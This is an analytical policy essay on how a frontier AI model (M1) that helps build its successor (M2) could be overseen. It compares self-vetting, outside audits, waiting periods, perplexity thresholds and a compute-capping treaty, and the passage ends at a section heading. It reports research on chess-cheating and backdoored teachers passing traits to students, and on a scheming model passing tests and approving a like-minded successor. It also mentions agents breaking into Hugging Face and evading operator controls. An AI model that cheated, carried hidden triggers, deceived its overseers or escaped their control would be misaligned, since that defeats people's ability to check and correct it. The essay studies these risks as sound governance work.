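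More complicated traits can pass in this way too. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a teacher that cheated at computer chess by methods such as overwriting the state of the board. Students trained only on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Another teacher had a backdoor, a behaviour that is particularly hard to vet for because it appears only after a trigger. This teacher answered in French if a prompt contained a female name. Its student did so on 23.5% of such prompts and never when the name was male. In both experiments, though, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its most likely next words or symbols, which carry more information than the finished text.

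Researchers disagree about how far this matters outside such experiments. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the effect to LoRA, a training method that needs relatively little compute because it leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it also depended on context. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same standing instructions as in training, but in 12.9% when it had none. The original model mentioned them in 8.9%.

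Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, then found the effect in a small model, Pythia-160M, even when they trained all its weights. They also found a far weaker effect between different models. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any control did, and the median increase among those students was 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and saw their pretraining data in different orders, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

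M1's data are therefore much more likely to pass hidden traits to M2 if the developer makes M2 by further training M1's pretrained network than if M2 starts as a new network. None of these experiments involved a frontier model building its own successor, and many of the traits were harmless preferences. But the experiments show that M1 and the staff could read every line of M2's training data, find nothing objectionable, and still miss a trait that M2 would pick up from the data.

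### Trusting the first link

No earlier system can vouch for M1, the first model in the chain, so people must find another reason to trust it. If M1 is scheming, it can approve an M2 that shares its aims, M2 can do the same for M3, and every check will pass. Critics can fairly say that vetting by generations moves the original problem to M1 without solving it.

Supporters can reply that the problem is easier to manage with M1. It is the weakest system in the chain, so people have their best chance of understanding it, and the developer has already watched it work. The staff also don't have to hand over everything at once. Redwood describes partial deference, in which people rely on AIs for some tasks while doing others themselves and keeping some control over the AIs. The staff could also get a second opinion from a model with different ancestry, which is less likely to share M1's flaws.

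These replies are good reasons to use M1's judgement, but they don't show that M1 is honest. As with any safety case that relies on AI advisers, the developer would first have to show by other means that M1 is trustworthy. Vetting by generations is therefore better as an addition to safety cases than as a replacement. Researchers have also yet to establish by experiment how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one.

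### What M1 would need before it vetted M2

M1 does not meet Redwood's conditions for full deference. Staff still choose the research directions and decide which results to trust, and a system that cannot yet do these things well should not decide whether to build M2. M1 could still do part of the vetting, such as searching M2's training code for errors.

Before relying on M1 even for that, the staff could build small models with hidden faults, including backdoors, and count how many M1 finds and reports. Some of the faults should resemble M1's own habits, since M1 may not recognise these as faults. As in the subliminal-learning experiments, the staff could also train one small copy of M2's network on M1's data and another on similar data from elsewhere, and compare the two. The comparison would reveal only the traits that somebody thought to test for.

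The developer would also have to keep the capability gap between M1 and M2 small, which may be difficult if M2's abilities jump during training. M1 could examine M2 at each of the pauses that a staged safety case already calls for.

If M1 reports that a particular file gives M2 a way around the monitor, the staff can open the file and look. They have nothing so definite to check when M1 reports that M2 is safe. A sensible rule would therefore let a specific objection from M1 stop the work until someone had investigated it, but would never treat M1's approval as enough to start it.

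## The view that outsiders should approve each step and limit its speed

Even with M1's help, the final decision about M2 would rest with staff whose employer wants M2 built. Supporters of outside approval object that even honest staff may read doubtful evidence generously when their employer gains from a favourable answer. They also object that once models help to build models, the next decision may arrive before anyone has understood the last system. Outside approval is meant to correct the bias, and a limit on speed gives the outsiders time to examine each system.

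Other industries already work this way. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that AI systems get less independent scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. They argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given the record of that approach elsewhere. Publishing more would only partly help, because many details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. Financial auditors handle this problem by reading private records and publishing a conclusion.

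AI companies make part of the argument themselves. OpenAI complains that it makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Amodei, quoted by thezvi, writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

### A red line without a definition

In March 2024, scientists at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing called for a red line under which no AI should improve itself or another AI unless a human explicitly approves the work and helps with it. Because a human must also help, the rule would bar M1 from building M2 alone even if somebody had approved the whole project at the start. But the human need not come from outside the company, and an engineer who clicks "approve" on M1's proposals without understanding them might satisfy the wording.

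In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) note that the criteria for meaningful approval were still unclear and try to clarify them. The paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and its authors include researchers at American and Chinese institutions. It defines two thresholds and sets out what developers should have in place before reaching each one.

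A developer reaches the first threshold when giving up AI agents would reduce the productivity of its software research more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers would. M1's developer has probably reached it. By this threshold, a developer's staff should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how its systems are trained and tested, and they should not rely on AI to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust the AI. They should also have tools that catch agents misusing computing power, for example by starting an unauthorised training run.

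A developer reaches the second threshold, which concerns speed, when AI agents could quickly (within a year, say) improve enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The improvement would have to require less than 100 times the computing power of a frontier training run, and no more help than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills could give. By that point, developers should be promptly telling their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk, including risks from models that only employees use. Their security should also be able to stop both well-funded attackers and the AI systems themselves from taking the software.

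These measures help make "meaningful approval" possible, because a person who understands how M2 is trained and tested could find grounds to refuse. But they don't give anyone outside the company a vote. Governments would receive information, but the paper says only that they might need new legal powers to act on it. It describes its thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action". It also says that most of the safety practices take more than two years to prepare, but Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code well before two years had passed.

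### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best outside evidence on how fast successive AI models are improving comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that by October 2026 the company was improving its models' abilities at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

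METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this number was very uncertain. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because one person's time saving does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

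The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. But automating more of the research could speed up progress further. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months but was not confident about that.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. In a statement reprinted by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder McCandlish defended the redactions on the grounds that the details might show other developers how to go faster. That defence is reasonable, but it means that a body with the power to approve M2 would have to see evidence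 that the public could not.

Access to the company's unreleased models made it hard to argue that progress had made one jump and otherwise kept its old pace. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR studied three recent unreleased models, known as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at public models could still argue that there had been a single jump.

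Anthropic finished training Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October, roughly while METR was working. An outside body that spent 11 weeks on each new model would soon fall behind a developer moving at that rate, unless the developer had to wait for it.

### From disclosure to a power to refuse

Amodei's proposals have become stricter as the evidence has accumulated. In 2025, Anthropic supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that disclosure was no longer enough, and compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before carrying passengers. He wanted independent testers to examine powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Under his proposal, the government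 could then block the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

A power over release would do little about M2, which could cause harm while only employees were using it. Amodei proposed in his outline of 30 November that the government should be able to block "internal frontier training/deployments" as well as commercial releases, through a defined administrative process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland (2026) quotes the main passages in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

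The other principles would supply the evidence for such decisions. A company would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. Embedded evaluators would judge whether the company's precautions were adequate and worked as described.

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has made a similar commitment. thezvi welcomes this but says neither company has delivered the full access it promised, because both want to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator who sees only what the company chooses to show is in a weaker position than an employee who happens to find a problem.

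Brundage and colleagues define four levels of audit, graded by how much the auditor has to take on trust. The lowest matches the best current practice. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for leading developers, auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's statements. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out such an audit. A regulator that approved M2 today would therefore rely partly on the developer's word.

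### Waiting periods

Amodei proposes a speed limit for frontier models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using such a model to make future frontier models more capable, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction under control.

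A simple calculation shows what this does to a chain of models. Suppose that each model takes *b* days to build, that it must then wait *w* days, and that only then can it start building the next. The number of generations in a year is

365 / (*b* + *w*).

| Days to build each model | No wait | 14-day wait | 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 36.5 | 15.2 | 4.3 |

The wait matters most when building is fast. If AI cut build time from 60 days to 10, a developer with no wait would go from about 6 generations a year to more than 36, but one with a 75-day wait would go only from 2.7 to 4.3. However fast building became, a 75-day wait would cap the rate at 4.9 generations a year, and a 14-day wait would cap it at 26.

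Real delays would probably be smaller than the table suggests. M1 and the staff could continue designing M3 while M2 waited, and a developer allowed fewer generations might make each one a bigger step. In a more detailed model by Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, a 60-to-90-day wait starting in January 2027 delays the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. He stresses that these estimates are highly uncertain. They also assume that the wait applies to every small improvement, an assumption he calls generous.

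That assumption matters because a developer can improve a model gradually. If the developer turned M1 into M2 through twenty small updates, it might be that no single update counted as "significantly" more capable. A workable law would have to compare each version with the last one that had completed a wait, rather than with the previous update.

Anthropic's own 14-day wait covers any newly trained model that advances the frontier, and the company may lengthen it. It exempts work on alignment, security and safety, which is sensible up to a point, since a more capable model might find faults that earlier ones missed. But such work can also increase a model's capabilities. For example, if M2 repaired a grader that had been rewarding M3 for cheating, M3 would become safer and probably more capable.

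Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up, would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to a Reuters report on Global News, the postponement freed staff to work on security and monitoring and helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. But in Lifland's model, it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. He thinks the model somewhat underestimates the effect.

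### Thresholds that every developer could share

OpenAI wants the industry to share capability limits that would apply however long developers took to reach them. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, Pachocki argues that developers should agree on a limit and say exactly what they must achieve before anyone goes beyond it. His example is finding a replacement for the current monitoring method, in which an overseer reads a model's written reasoning.

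He would measure ability partly by perplexity. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = the average of −ln *p* over all the tokens in a text,

and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. For example, if a model gave the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity would be 4. On average, it was as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely options. Lower scores are better.

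OpenAI measures its models on its own internal code. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but says he does not know what they will be.

A measure of this kind is useful for authorisation because developers can calculate it during pretraining, before a model has learned to carry out long tasks, and because it works the same way whether people or AI did the research. It also picks up improvements that a limit on computing power would miss, such as a training method that gets more from the same chips. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure, so another measure would help regulators.

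Perplexity leaves out the effects of later training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's own graph, although they are almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and from models that reason step by step, so a perplexity limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score would have missed most of it.

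Equal improvements in the score may also represent very different gains in ability. No model can predict text perfectly, because some of it is unpredictable, and nobody knows the lowest achievable score. A model that improves from 0.76 to 0.70 eliminates more than a third of its avoidable error if the lowest achievable score is 0.60, but only about an eighth if it is 0.30.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports doubts from other developers too. Google DeepMind researchers say a low score does not prove accuracy, and Microsoft's AI chief shares Pachocki's concern about comparing companies. A common test would make comparison easier, but a developer that wanted to stay under the limit could leave text similar to the test's out of its training data so that its model did worse on it.

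OpenAI proposes to use perplexity alongside other tests, which answers part of this criticism. It has not proposed a first limit or a date, or said who would decide whether a company had met the conditions for going further. It acknowledges that interpreting the standards will require judgement, but unless someone is named to do this, each company would interpret them for itself.

### What developers must do before training

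At the end of 2026, the main American rules do not require a developer to get an outsider's consent before it trains a frontier model. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading companies signed in September, is voluntary. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to an Associated Press report, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Altman says the companies also agreed in the accord to establish safety standards and best practices, and he wants them to discuss perplexity as part of that work. A standards body formed by the companies could settle how to measure capability, but it would still need some way to make a member stop.

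Official guidance deals mainly with what to do when something goes wrong. In October the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten practices for handling incidents in training and evaluation. ExecutiveGov reports that the practices concern AI agents that get around their operators' controls without being told to. Under the practices, developers should watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, notify the government and confirm that they have contained the agents before letting them resume work. This last step resembles authorisation, but it applies only after an incident, developers carry it out themselves, and the practices are voluntary.

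State laws are binding but require less. Amodei describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents. A developer with a poor safety plan could still comply fully by publishing the plan and following it.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires a developer to notify the European Commission when a model reaches, or is going to reach, a set amount of training computation. The developer must also assess and reduce serious risks from its most capable models, but it doesn't need the Commission's permission before training.

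### Too short, too weak, or in the wrong hands

Lifland calls the 60-to-90-day wait a good first step but doubts it allows nearly enough time. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. He therefore wants an immediate pause and an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. They disagree mainly about how hard alignment is. If a few extra months of work on each model would reveal its important faults, Amodei's wait could be long enough. But if researchers still need basic discoveries, as Lifland believes, 90 days would let them run the existing tests more carefully without making those tests adequate.

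They also disagree about method. Amodei sees more promise in blocking models that reach set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security, while Lifland sees more in capping the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap is easier to enforce, because an inspector can measure chip use without judging whether a model is safe. But it would also restrict developers with excellent safety evidence.

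Other critics doubt that outsiders could tell whether a company was keeping its promises. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. Anthropic also decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. The blog accepts that there was some delay, because the company mentioned one of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators could check dates and records of what a model worked on, so this criticism supports giving them proper access rather than dropping the wait.

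thezvi worries that assessments and tests will have no "teeth". A company that wants to satisfy the letter of the law can write a report that reveals little, and Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and another that it uses itself. A power to block training would give the tests some force. Cotra, a researcher at METR, has shown why it matters who holds that power. From her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's safety policy, the company seems already to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Her opinion obliges Anthropic to do nothing.

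Giving a regulator that power creates a different danger. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would control it. Le Pogam also expects large companies to write the rules and use them to shut out competitors.

The complaint about officials leaves out parts of Amodei's June proposal, which limited the government's power to the four named risks and called for protection against political favouritism. But those are aims, and an administration that ETV Bharat describes as encouraging companies to police themselves might appoint a regulator who approved everything. Brundage and colleagues want a separate body to oversee the auditors and withdraw their accreditation if necessary. They would also require auditors to disclose financial ties and to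 wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs.

The charge that a waiting period protects the leading companies is weaker. If one developer needs 10 days to build a model and a rival needs 60, the faster one gets through six times as many generations, but only 1.6 times as many if both must also wait 75 days after each model. The company with the most automated research therefore loses the most from a wait. Expensive tests and paperwork, however, could well favour companies with large legal departments.

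Regulators may also know too little to decide well. Amodei raises this difficulty himself. Lifland thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable given the state of the science, but he would still rather have governments decide than trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

### Applying for permission to build M2

Under Amodei's outline, the developer would submit a risk assessment before pretraining M2. The agency could not examine M2 yet, so it would judge the developer's plans and security, and M1's record. It could approve pretraining only up to a stated perplexity score and require the developer to reapply before training further. Licensed testers would examine M2 before the developer's staff began to use it.

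The wait before M2 could work on M3 should end with a decision by the agency. If M2 may start on day 76 unless the agency objects, an agency that is short of staff or unsure of the evidence will approve it by doing nothing. During the wait, the agency should also stop the developer from training M3 with M1's help. Otherwise, M3 might be nearly finished before anyone has reached a conclusion about M2. Evaluators would need a record of every task M2 did under the safety exemption to check whether any of them had made M3 more capable.

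M1 could not lawfully begin if it were acting alone, because the red line requires human assistance as well as approval. An agency would also have no company staff to question about what M1 was doing.

Independent outsiders have less reason than the staff to approve M2 wrongly, but they would be no better at judging a more capable system, and if they relied on M1 for help, they would be exposed to M1's faults too. More time will settle some doubts, such as whether a known weakness in the monitoring has been fixed. But if the evidence about M2's aims is still inconclusive after 75 days, an agency that must find M2 safe before approving it will have to keep extending the wait, which in practice would ban M2 until the science improved.

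## The view that building should wait for scientific consensus and public consent

Some scientists and campaigners want governments to impose that ban openly, before any developer applies for permission. An agency that approves systems one at a time can learn from its mistakes only while they can still be corrected. These critics think that one mistake about a sufficiently capable system could be permanent. They add that the people it would harm never agreed to the risk.

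### Why the first attempt may be the only one

Engineers usually learn from failure. If a rocket explodes, they study the wreckage, change the design and launch another. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI's Technical Governance Team argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that people could not recover this way from a failure in a system able to take power from them permanently. The first system that can escape correction would therefore have to be right from the start.

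Tests on weaker or well-guarded systems may not help much, since a scheming system would behave well in most of them. Suppose the staff think that M2 has a 50% chance of being a schemer, that an honest M2 would certainly pass their tests, and that a scheming one would pass 95% of the time. If M2 passes, the chance that it is scheming falls only to about 49%. The staff would learn far more from what M2 did once it could escape, but by then it would be too late to act on what they learned.

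Scher and colleagues point out that developers still cannot reliably stop models from cheating on tasks or lying to users. They see little reason to expect developers to solve the harder problems that appear only in more capable systems. They also want developers to stop before training, because nobody can reliably predict which abilities a run will produce, and once a dangerous model exists, governments must control everyone who can run it.

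The case for waiting depends on how suddenly AI systems become impossible to correct. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and people were still able to stop them, so some failures happen early enough for people to learn from them. Supporters of a ban can answer that the failures people notice come mostly from systems that are bad at hiding them. The case for waiting is therefore stronger for a large jump in ability than for a small one. M2 would be a large jump, since it is expected to outperform its own overseers at AI research.

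Experts disagree about whether the risk is small. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. These estimates are opinions, but nobody has measured failure rates that could replace them.

The objection about consent would remain even if the risk were small, just as a surgeon with an excellent record still needs the patient's agreement. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, as complaining that "nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK". No project could obtain every person's agreement, and societies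 usually accept shared risks, such as those of nuclear power, through elected governments. The demand therefore makes most sense as a call for a public decision rather than an individual veto.

### Two conditions for lifting a ban

The best-known version of this standard is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its signatories want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports building it. The statement has 71,390 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and of political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

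Stuart Russell, another AI researcher who signed, told the institute that this is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. But its effect is a ban until both conditions are met. Even then, governments would not have to lift the ban, because the statement sets only the minimum conditions for doing so.

The definition of superintelligence is also open to dispute. The statement describes AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release Hardin wrote says "most". The ban would cover a system that did so on 60% of tasks under the press release's definition, but not under the statement's.

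The statement also does not explain how to recognise a consensus. Governments could survey researchers and require, say, nine in ten to put the chance of catastrophe below one in a thousand, but they would first have to decide whose answers count and whether to include company employees. The statement requires agreement that superintelligence *will* be built safely, not just that it could be, so researchers would have to trust the developers' conduct as well as the method.

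If evidence from weaker systems may not carry over to more capable ones, scientists cannot reach a well-founded consensus just by collecting more of it. They would need a theory that explains why a method would keep working in a system nobody has built, and that has made correct predictions each time abilities grew. Such a theory would still fall short of proving safety, but no developer is close to having one.

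### What Americans told pollsters

Public consent is easier to measure than scientific consensus, though poll results depend heavily on the question asked. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a poll of 2,000 American adults taken from 29 September to 5 October 2025. 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. The same share supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe.

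*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the report by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, gives a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. It also includes the text respondents read first, which described superhuman AI as far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks and mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks". Of the 64%, nearly half (30% of all adults) chose "never".

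Max Tegmark, the institute's president, overstated the poll's result when he said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. Only 5% wanted development as quickly as possible, but 16% wanted either that or development through normal business processes, and another 16% had no clear position.

Eight months later, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies (*AI Toplines*, 2026). The "ban" option would make it "illegal for the time being" to build systems more powerful than today's, until more research had proved them safe. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred "regulatory guardrails", meaning compulsory safety and security measures, to the ban by 66% to 21%. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. The survey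 used an opt-in web panel and had a margin of error of 4.2 points.

In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute interprets support for the ban as mainly a refusal to leave AI unregulated. This is plausible, but the poll described the guardrails option as requiring models to include protections that keep AI from evading human control. Supporters of a ban deny that anyone knows how to build such protections. The poll therefore doesn't show what voters would choose if they doubted that guardrails would work.

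A developer could not claim strong public support for building superintelligence now on the basis of either poll. Both polls covered only Americans, but a failure would affect everyone. Americans also disagree about whether to coordinate with other countries on AI. In a May poll of 1,002 registered voters, six in ten Democrats favoured coordinating, while six in ten Republicans preferred to act independently (Fox News, 2026).

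### A treaty that counts computation

Scher and colleagues drafted their agreement to show how governments could enforce a prohibition. The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members would not build superintelligence or allow anyone in their territory to build it. The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations in a training run as a proxy for the resulting model's ability, which nobody can predict beforehand.

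| Operations in a new training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Inspectors from the United States and China must both approve in writing, after a review of the code and data |
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval or monitoring |

The draft agreement would make it illegal to use more than 10²³ operations for further training of models that predate it. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the draft would also outlaw new models of a size that companies had already built by 2025.

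Inspectors would check the limits by tracking chips. The time a run takes is

operations needed / (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second).

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can manage about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second under good conditions, so sixteen of them would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. The draft therefore lets people keep up to 16 such chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, without supervision. Owners would have 120 days to move any larger group to a declared site, where inspectors could use cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of the declared work. Inspectors could also require connections between chips that are fast enough for running a finished model but too slow for training a large one.

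The draft also bans some research, including work on much more efficient training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a result that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²² in a little over four years (3^4.2 ≈ 100), and nobody would be monitoring runs of that size. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but a limit on computation would not stay effective without such restrictions.

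Either superpower could veto a change to the limits. They could lift the restrictions after alignment researchers had built a record of solving problems over several years and agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. The authors also suggest requiring strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored development project, and they expect the halt might last decades. Their list covers scientific consensus in much more detail than the statement does, but it includes no test of public support.

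A single country could adopt a narrower rule. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, from ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, proposes a national regulator that would license training above 10²⁵ operations. The regulator would prohibit superintelligent systems, systems without a safety case, and the use of AI to improve other AI.

### A deal first, and a fallback

The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, wants a long slowdown but not necessarily a complete halt. Its *AI 2040* presents its preferred course, Plan A, as a story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two governments verify each other's compliance, and several companies in different countries slowly make their systems more capable. Thomas Larsen of the project told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed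 to just a single year".

In his December 2026 response to Amodei, Lifland doubts that using AI to speed up safety research would remove the need for many years of slower progress. He wants an immediate pause to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, followed by a very strong effort to negotiate. He would accept either Plan A or "Plan S", his name for the draft by Scher and colleagues.

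If talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, Lifland would turn to Plan B. The United States would resume development, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead, while trying to slow China down. The opening pause would make this harder, because each month of unsuccessful talks would use up part of the lead that Plan B relies on. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up after only about six months of an American pause. Pausing first still makes sense if it makes a deal much more likely, but Lifland would need to decide in advance when to give up on talks.

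### Cheating, delay and the missing exit

In his November essay, Amodei gives three reasons for considering a pause "both infeasible and undesirable": authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

Amodei's worry about authoritarian states is a good reason to oppose an American pause with no end date, but a weaker reason to oppose a verified agreement that stops China too, and he wants more coordination with China. Such an agreement depends on verification. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips, but are unsure about one with 1,000. By the formula above, 1,000 hidden H100s could complete a run at the 10²⁴ limit in about 12 days. A run a hundred times larger would take them more than three years,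 so having to hide the chips would still slow a cheat down considerably.

Under the draft, any member may request a surprise inspection of a suspected site, but the ruling council must approve it unanimously. The council's first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. Spy agencies would partly make up for blocked inspections, as would whistleblowers, to whom the draft offers asylum. As with any agreement between rivals, a country that still expected to cheat successfully would gain from everyone else's restraint.

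Delay would also do harm. Amodei, who trained as a biologist, took up AI because he thought it would eventually be the best way to speed up medical research. Under the draft, people could go on using existing models and developing AI for particular purposes such as finding drugs, but they would go without any benefits that only a more capable general system could provide. As a rough illustration, if such a system would prevent 10 million deaths a year, a ten-year delay would lead to 100 million more deaths. The delay would save as many lives on average if it cut the chance of everyone dying by 1.25 percentage points (100 million out of 8 billion). Someone who puts the risk at 10% could easily think the delay worthwhile. Amodei would not, since he thinks good choices can make the risk "very small" without it.

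Supporters of Plan A reply that people would not have to give up growth. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the project's scenario still has economic growth roughly doubling every year. That figure comes from a story about the future, so it reflects the project's hopes and is not evidence of how a slowdown would affect growth.

Amodei has said he would stop building if he came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Supporters of a ban would allow building only after scientists agreed that safe AI was possible and that developers knew how to make it. Unlike his rule, theirs forbids building while the evidence is inconclusive.

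Their rule may also be impossible to satisfy. In the poll for the Future of Life Institute, 30% of adults wanted nobody ever to build superhuman AI, so even a perfect demonstration of safety might win over no more than 70%. Scientists could also disagree indefinitely, and a halt would deprive them of more capable systems to study. The best reply is to set the conditions in advance, with a named survey, a required majority and a review date. Plan A partly avoids the problem because researchers could study somewhat stronger systems as they went, but this would carry some of the risk that a complete halt would rule out.

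A long halt would also give governments powers they could abuse, such as the power to monitor the jobs of former AI researchers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it less dangerous than letting perhaps one to ten people control the first superintelligence. That comparison assumes that somebody would manage to control it.

### What would have to change before anyone built M2

The developer could not earn permission for M2 through its own efforts, however good its safety case. Alignment researchers outside the company would have to test its methods for years and agree that they worked. Governments would have to find a fair way to ask the public for consent.

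Whether M2 needs such permission depends on which version of the ban applies. M2 would be better than people at AI research but perhaps not at nearly everything else, so it might not count as superintelligence under the statement. The draft treaty would still stop it, because training a frontier model takes far more than 10²⁴ operations. Under Plan A, the developer might reach M2's level through a series of smaller systems over several years.

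M1 is a problem for the treaty even if nobody trains M2. Scher and colleagues set their limits assuming that running the models of August 2025 would do little to bring superintelligence closer. M1 already does most of its developer's engineering, and it could look for better training methods on chips it is legally allowed to use. If it did so on its own, it would break the research ban before it trained anything. Inspectors would have to monitor what M1 was working on, which Scher and colleagues expect to be harder and more intrusive than spotting a training run.

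The public would also need to know what it was approving. M2's purpose is to help build M3, so a vote for M2 could commit people to a series of systems that nobody had yet described to them. A government that took consent seriously would have to ask the public again before M2 began that work.

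## The view that no prior approval is needed, and the argument from rivals

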